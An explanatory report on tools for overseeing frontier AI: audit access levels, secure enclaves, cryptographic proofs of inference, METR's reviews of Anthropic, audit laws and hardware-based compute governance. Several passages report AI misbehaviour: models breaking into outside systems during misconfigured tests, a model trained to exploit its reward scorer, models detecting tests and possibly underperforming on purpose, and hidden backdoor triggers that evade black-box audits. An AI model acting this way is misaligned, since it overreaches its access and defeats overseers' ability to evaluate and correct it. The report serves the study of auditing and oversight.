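The companies also have much discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also decides when a model is safe enough for the public, by a standard it sets itself. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it announced Fable 5. Anthropic says government testers and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, so the decision may well have been sound.

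Leaving the choice to government would not solve this by itself, as the unexplained order of 12 June showed. Anthropic responded by calling for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same demand could apply to Anthropic's own decisions. A law could make companies publish their criteria, give rejected applicants reasons and let them appeal to someone independent, none of which requires a new technique.

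Research could help by reducing the number of people who need vetting. Many users complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic says it is hard to make safeguards both strong and precise because cybersecurity has helpful and destructive uses. If a model could reliably tell someone repairing their own system from someone attacking another's, companies could offer more of its abilities to everyone. Telling them apart may be impossible in some cases, because both can send the same code and ask the same question.

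## Tools for auditing AI systems and their developers

In an audit, someone other than the team that built an AI system examines the system or its developer against stated criteria. How much outside testers can learn about a model such as Fable 5 depends on what the developer lets them see. An auditor may be able only to query the model, or also to inspect its internals, read the developer's records and question its staff.

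### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was an early argument that auditors need to do more than query a model to audit it rigorously. As far as was publicly known at the time, developers who volunteered for outside audits gave auditors only black-box access and a few documents. The paper compares black-box access with white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and used the model.

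| Access | What the auditor can do | A fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | A refusal that fails when the user rewords the request |
| White-box | Use the weights to search for failures, study internal representations, retrain the model | Dangerous knowledge that safety training has suppressed but not removed |
| Documents, data, logs and interviews | Check how the developer trained, tested and used the model | Illegal images in the training data, or an incident nobody noticed |

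Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists, but if they find none, they can only put an upper bound on how common it is. If an auditor sends *n* randomly chosen requests and sees no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean answers, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 requests, which would mean 100,000 failures a day for a service that answers 100 million requests daily. This bound holds only for requests like those in the test.

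An auditor who can only query a model is unlikely to discover that someone has trained it to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 8 trillion possibilities, and an auditor trying 1,000 a second would need about 250 years to try them all. An auditor who also has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input, or to the model's internal state, push it towards a failure. This makes the search far more efficient, though it still might not find the phrase.

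White-box access can also provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor could train a simple program to guess from the model's internal state whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no such program did better than chance, the model would probably not be adapting its answers to that information.

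Some faults can be found only in records of what a model did. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit evaluator, and found in them a fourth incident from January. Nobody could have learned of that break-in by querying the model. METR did not discover it, but its request for records led Anthropic to look again. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

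### What later studies found

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compared the kinds of access more directly. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that scored its answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because the software supposedly rewarded this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the one that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but one unsuccessful team is a small sample, and the experiment does not show whether the weights, the data or both made the difference.

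For *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied questions for the model. Auditors with access to a model's internals may therefore still lack good methods for interpreting them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. This access carries less risk of leaks than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system actually behaves. The last advantage has become less certain. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. The models could also deliberately perform badly on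 a test of dangerous abilities. More realistic tests reduce this problem, but Anthropic's methods for measuring how often models recognise a test are imperfect.

### Secure enclaves

Developers have good reason not to hand their weights to every auditor. One way to avoid this is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An audit inside one could work like this:

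1. The developer and auditor agree on a test program and on which results it may release.
2. The chip loads the program, computes its digital fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer controls.
3. Both sides check the signature and fingerprint. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions.
4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

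*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented technical approaches to keeping a model's weights secret from the auditor and the auditor's questions secret from the developer. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training the model to pass them.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), by Marcin Chrapek and colleagues, found that an Nvidia H100 chip processed only 4–8% less text with its protections switched on, and that the loss shrank as the workload grew. But the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones. According to the workshop summary, current systems are typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes of memory.

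Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the keys. Physical attacks are a particular problem if the developer keeps the machine in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge the signatures an auditor would rely on. Keeping the machine in a locked enclosure that records tampering, or in a neutral location, would make such an attack harder.

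Developers may improve enclaves for their own reasons. Anthropic describes them as a way to protect its model weights from theft and to prove that customers' data stays private. Auditors could benefit from this commercial work, much as governance benefited from the software that located Yahoo's users.

### Cryptographic proofs

An auditor could check a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, instead of trusting a chip. This would address a basic weakness of audits, that a company could have one model audited and serve customers another. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs without revealing the model's weights.

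The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then answers requests and generates a proof for each answer that someone may want to check. The checker needs only the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof. If the answer came from different weights, the check fails.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that preparing a commitment covering roughly 16 million requests took about 39 minutes. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in around 20 seconds. Generating proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

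FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens at its reported speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove the same number of tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

An auditor can check a random sample of answers, since proving every answer would still take far too much computation. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests. If the auditor picks 300 past requests at random, the chance of missing every substitution is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the speeds Anthropic measured, one H100 could generate 300 full-length proofs in about 47 minutes, and an ordinary processor could check them in about an hour and a half. The company would have to record its answers before learning which ones the auditor had chosen.

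A more serious obstacle is that FlashProve works only with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same request. Commercial services usually do neither. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of the model matched the provable version's top choice at every word. An honest company could therefore fail an exact check. Looser checks are possible but provide weaker assurance. The prototype also handles only short texts and does not hide the model's architecture.

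Other researchers accept weaker guarantees in return for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) record the steps of a computation and reveal only a random sample for checking. This cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which was about 15 times as fast as the best full proof it was compared with. Both methods were tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proofs about training, such as proofs of how much computation a developer used, are at an earlier stage.

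Cryptography does not entirely remove the need for trust. Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to establish that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. Even a perfect proof would show only which weights produced an answer. Someone would still have to find out whether the model with those weights was safe.

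### Working on the developer's premises

The most flexible method is to have auditors examine confidential information on site. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They also note that financial auditors see confidential information under contracts, professional standards and laws on conflicts of interest.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can investigate risks, incidents and safety practices and publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove limited categories of information,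 such as customer data and certain details of a model's architecture.

This takes skilled people a long time, though it does not slow the model down. METR staff worked for months on a single assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The developer has to trust the auditors not to leak what they learn. The public has to trust that the developer has not hidden anything important and that the auditors are still independent after months in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has been a commercial partner since 2025, so it has some interest in Anthropic's success.

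### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published two sets of findings about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, both from work that began before the October agreement. They differ in how much METR saw and how much it could tell the public:

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe | How much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research |
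| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report, other private data and interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

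This conclusion is reassuring, but the public has little reason to be confident that it will hold. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, it could rise with each stronger model, and an assessment using the same methods might miss the change. Anthropic also left examples out of the public report that led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The internal report was therefore more useful to them than the published one, though it was still Anthropic's account of itself.

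For the November assessment, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range about 1.3 to 3 times). Most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and includes a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

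The deeper access led METR to disagree with Anthropic on a point that mattered for policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for accelerating research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis, so the timing does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

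### Secrets that remain

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but developers' concern for their secrets is reasonable. Enclaves and supervised access could partly address that concern by letting auditors use white-box methods without taking the weights away. Legislators could then demand closer scrutiny without forcing companies to risk theft. Steinhardt hopes research will remove trade-offs like this one between scrutiny and security.

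METR's November assessment shows a limit of auditing, because redactions kept readers from seeing evidence that the auditors had seen. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate too.

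Cryptography could help settle a dispute over a precise calculation, such as a model's score on a fixed test. It would help much less when experts interpret the evidence differently, because the public would need to see the evidence to judge their interpretations. A second team of auditors with the same access could check the first team's judgement without publishing confidential evidence. A second audit would require money and qualified people more than a new technique.

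### Audit duties and the supply of auditors

Legislators have begun requiring audits before these problems are solved. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. Like the deadlines in technology-forcing rules, the delay gives developers and auditors time to prepare, although supervised access is already possible.

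The White House Accord on Super Intelligence moves faster but is voluntary. President Trump signed it in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

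The US AI accord sets a deadline for companies to hire auditors, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, to put in place minimum standards for their controls, which the auditors will check. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both say they had passed an audit even if one had shown its auditor far more than the other.

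Some qualified auditors exist. In early 2026 METR piloted an assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Britain's AI Security Institute, Apollo and SecureBio also evaluate advanced models. But according to the AViD workshop summary, outside evaluators often have very limited resources and see little of how developers build their models. Six METR staff now work with one company. If all six signatories wanted a similar arrangement, they would need dozens of people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them.

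Better tools would let auditors examine more. For example, an auditor could use AI to search millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did after its fourth incident. But the shortage also depends on who pays auditors and whether anyone must listen to them, and better tools would not change either of these.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City required audits before anyone had established how they would work. A law passed in 2021 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city postponed enforcement until July 2023 while it wrote the detailed rules.

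The law requires a simple calculation. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the calculation does not test whether the tool's scores predict job performance.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices required by law. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Employers that posted neither were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covered only tools that replaced human judgement or substantially assisted it, and employers could decide for themselves whether theirs qualified. An outsider could not tell whether an employer was ignoring the law or was not covered by it.

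Enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that sold the tools, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They also blamed lobbying for narrowing the law's scope until most companies considered their tools exempt.

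New York therefore had a formula but lacked much of what an audit needs. Better software could have helped auditors analyse private data securely, but legislators would still have had to give them a right to the data and define the law's scope clearly. Illinois will find it easier to identify the companies its law covers, because only a few develop frontier models and they are hard to overlook. Its auditors will have a harder technical job, however, because no simple ratio measures the risk of a catastrophe.

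### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

A weak audit can do harm if people trust it too much. An employer can publish a good impact ratio for a tool that makes poor decisions, and an AI company can advertise that it has passed an audit whose tests were easy. The risk grows if the company chooses the auditor, limits what the auditor sees and can stop publication. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic itself has warned that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Flawed tests can be easy to manipulate and give different results after minor changes, such as reordering the answers to a multiple-choice question.

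An auditor can report that a developer's evidence is weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, and METR issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the public report. In October, METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low but criticised the evidence for that conclusion. Without these reviews, the public would have had only Anthropic's account.

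This reply depends on the auditor being free to publish. Anthropic did not use its veto in October, but when a company has such a right, the public cannot know whether it has blocked other reviews. METR's newer agreement is better in this respect because it lets METR publish without approval. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors also disclose what access they had and what methods they used, so that readers can tell a six-month investigation from an afternoon of queries. Illinois or the accord's signatories could require both practices without waiting for faster proofs or larger enclaves.

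## Checking where AI chips are and what they compute

Auditors can examine a model only if they know it exists and its developer gives them access. A government that suspects a secret training run in another country cannot query the model or interview the staff. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and one company, Nvidia, sells most of those chips. Many proposals for AI rules and treaties therefore start with the hardware.

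### Why regulators count computing power

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that computing power has three properties that make it easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, since a large training run needs buildings and power that are hard to hide. It is excludable, since a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, while anyone can copy an algorithm. It is also quantifiable, since engineers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

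The EU's AI Act relies on such a count. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and gives its developer extra duties. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so a developer with 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month.

Developers themselves report how much computation a training run used, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figure. A developer who rents chips could also split a run between cloud companies. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which its developers could in theory have disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

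### Chips after the sale

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls apply when a chip is sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, has had no reliable way to know where chips go after the sale, a policy researcher told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The non-profit C4ADS (2026) traced some of the routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

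Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing any. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Tracking chips' locations does not reveal these rentals, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. In November 2026 the Commerce Department limited how much computing power Chinese firms can rent, and required licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ChinaTalk warns that if a rule covers only foreign data centres, Chinese firms could rent from data centres in the suburbs of Washington instead.

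Limits on renting chips depend on cloud companies knowing their customers. Banks already have to check who owns a business and what it does, and a cloud company could do the same for anyone who rents many chips. It could also add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the authorities as the total neared a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. These checks are simple for one company to do, but a customer it refuses can go to another provider or another country, and no single provider can see all of a run that is split among several.

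### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed proposals from 2022 to 2026 for governing AI through hardware and sorted them into 20 mechanisms. He rated each on a four-point scale, adapted from technology readiness levels. Where a mechanism spans two levels, the table uses the one he lists first:

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verifying claims | Enforcement |
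|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI training from patterns of chip use; power monitoring | Inspections | Refusing cloud service; export controls; licensing or reporting of large runs; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term (needs engineering) | Identity checks on customers; chip location; chip registries | – | – |
| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip | Secure enclaves; proofs of training; a separate "guarantee processor"; remotely checked licences | Off-switches in chips; remote slowing or disabling |
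| Speculative | – | Training that needs several parties' cryptographic approval | Limits on links between chips |

Even some of the mechanisms in the top row have not been tested against someone determined to defeat them. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic, but only among cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested whether it works when a customer disguises a training run as something else. The software would also flag some honest customers by mistake. If it were wrong 5% of the time about every kind of job, and one job in a hundred were AI training, about five in six of its flags would be false.

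Counting operations on the chip itself would give a regulator a figure that did not come from the developer. Engineers have proposed three methods. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use only 0.5% of an H100's transistors, though Ansari doubts that blocks so small could also hold the defences they would need. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The cheapest option is to adapt counters that chips already have, but those counters are designed for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's built-in software.

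Nobody has built a working prototype of a meter designed for regulators. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that enough of the new chips would come into use about 4 years after that. If work had started when he published in April 2026, meters would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

He then asked which mechanisms would suit four settings:

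- **Regulation within one country** can mostly rely on what exists or nearly exists, such as cloud companies' records and identity checks.
- **An agreement between two countries** would need ways to check claims without full trust, such as chip location, along with export controls.
- **A treaty among many countries** would need on-chip meters, proofs of training and off-switches, as well as inspections.
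- **Self-regulation** can use only what companies will adopt voluntarily, such as their own records and secure enclaves.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. The gap looks somewhat smaller in his own ratings, because inspections, power monitoring and controls on chipmaking equipment also suit a treaty well and are possible today. Countries could start with inspections and accept more uncertainty about what the chips were computing. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, and chipmakers may have made more progress than they have published.

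Ansari's standard for treaties is that tampering should leave evidence that an inspector could find later. He does not think the hardware has to be impossible to tamper with. The security features on an H100 keep cloud customers from spying on each other, but they do little against someone who has the chip in a laboratory. Even a government, though, could hardly open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so it would do better to introduce a flaw during design or manufacturing.

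He advises legislators to fund research on the immature mechanisms and not to pass laws that presuppose them. Congress took the opposite approach with the catalytic converter, but regulators could already test a car's exhaust, whereas there is no established test of whether a chip's meter would survive an attack by a foreign government.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Checking location is much closer to being ready. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key. The signature shows which chip answered. The server also measures how long the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be because nothing travels faster than light.

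Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. If a signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, it had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away if the signal went through fibre. A cautious regulator would use 1,500 km, the limit for light in a vacuum, because a smuggler could relay the signal by radio, which travels faster than light in fibre.

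Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because that round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds even in a vacuum. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur with a slow connection. An owner can add delay but cannot remove the delay caused by distance, so only a fast reply proves much about where the chip is.

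Replies to several servers narrow the area, but the method still works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a one-millisecond reply to a server there would not quite rule China out. Elsewhere, knowing the rough area is usually enough for export controls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that measuring delay was the most promising way to check location. Ansari cites the report's estimate that a software version, with several dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years.

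If someone extracted a chip's signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with other processors, a computer in Malaysia could sign responses for a chip in China. Delay checks also reveal nothing about a chip that is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using them to decide where to send inspectors. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found delay checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommended combining them with a small number of inspections, according to a summary on CSET's *export controls* page.

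Neither method shows what a chip has been computing. In November 2026 Will Depue, an American researcher, published a method for inferring from a finished model what kind of chip it was trained on. A model's weights start as random numbers, and the order in which a chip generates them depends on the chip's design. Traces of that order can survive in the published weights. The method identified the declared hardware for all 24 models used to test it, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, and it linked six Chinese models to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. It cannot show whether the companies smuggled those chips or legally rented them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. It also works only on open-weight models, and now that it is public, a developer could evade it by generating the starting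 numbers on a different chip.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make companies check that exported AI chips stay where they should. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 later that month, but the approved version did not require companies to track chips' location, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

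Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives a different account of what Nvidia believed. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, but one of Nvidia's own products supports his account. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips. It can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

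Customers could at first decline to install the software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to stop smuggling. By early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to install it if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

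The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress has not yet passed it but probably will. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The R Street Institute, in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), objects that attaching the proposal to the defence bill has prevented a proper debate.

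*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which gives the department up to a year and limits it to techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That limit is nearly the opposite of a technology-forcing rule, because a better method invented the following year would not increase what the law requires. It also makes Nvidia's recent announcements important, since they are evidence of what was feasible when the law passed. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the department may accept "periodic" audits in place of tracking, and that a smuggler who knows when the auditor is coming can borrow chips to fill the racks.

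The bill advanced because of political pressure as well as the technique. Nvidia had suitable software almost a year earlier. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for 11 days after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. Foster said the scandal had won the bill more support, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Working software probably made it harder for opponents to argue that tracking was impossible, but political pressure determined when Congress would act.

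### What nuclear test bans suggest

Negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1958, experts from East and West meeting in Geneva concluded that about 170 monitoring posts on land and some ships could identify underground explosions of five kilotons or more. American tests later that year produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed, which meant that more earthquakes would look like possible bombs. In 1959, an American physicist calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

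The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union, which suspected the visits would be used for spying, offered no more than three. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, but not underground. Other countries could detect most of the banned tests without entering Soviet or American territory, for instance by collecting fallout from the air.

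This is unusually good evidence that feasibility can shape a rule, because the same governments accepted a ban on some nuclear tests but not on the kind that was hardest to detect. The comparison is imperfect because the public mainly feared fallout, which underground tests largely contain, and weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing somewhere.

Seismology then improved quickly, largely because the Pentagon paid for it. In the 1960s the United States set up about 120 standard seismic stations around the world, so that scientists could compare recordings. They learned that an earthquake usually produces stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion that sends equally strong waves through its interior, a difference that distinguishes most earthquakes from bombs. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the main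 Soviet test site, showing that the Soviet government could accept such monitoring.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network is planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, and most are running. In 2006, when the network was far from complete, more than 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first test, an explosion of less than a kiloton.

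The treaty has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating, but they also doubted that it could keep its weapons reliable without testing them. Better seismology addressed much of the concern about cheating, but it could not resolve India's objection that the treaty did not commit countries with nuclear weapons to give them up.

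Computation on chips is harder to monitor from abroad than explosions are. A bomb shakes the ground, and people in other countries can record the tremor without its owner's cooperation. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does running a climate model. To tell them apart reliably, a foreign inspector would need access to the building or a meter that the chipmaker had built in.

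### Objections to governing through chips

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give Americans access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. A delay check reveals only a chip's identity and rough location, and it does not need to read the owner's data. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, quotes a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring kill switches. But Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia's cloud service much more than location, including how heavily customers use their chips. Customers can inspect its code, unlike the Clipper chip's secret cipher, but a foreign government may still prefer chips that send nothing to an American company.

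Sovereignty becomes a more serious problem when someone can switch a chip off. In one proposal that Ansari describes, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would make advanced chips check their licence before they connect. Countries that import chips would then depend on whoever issues the licences. International nuclear inspectors have no comparable power, since they cannot shut a reactor down. Some researchers suggest requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Location checks avoid most of this problem, but they would not stop a smuggled chip from running.

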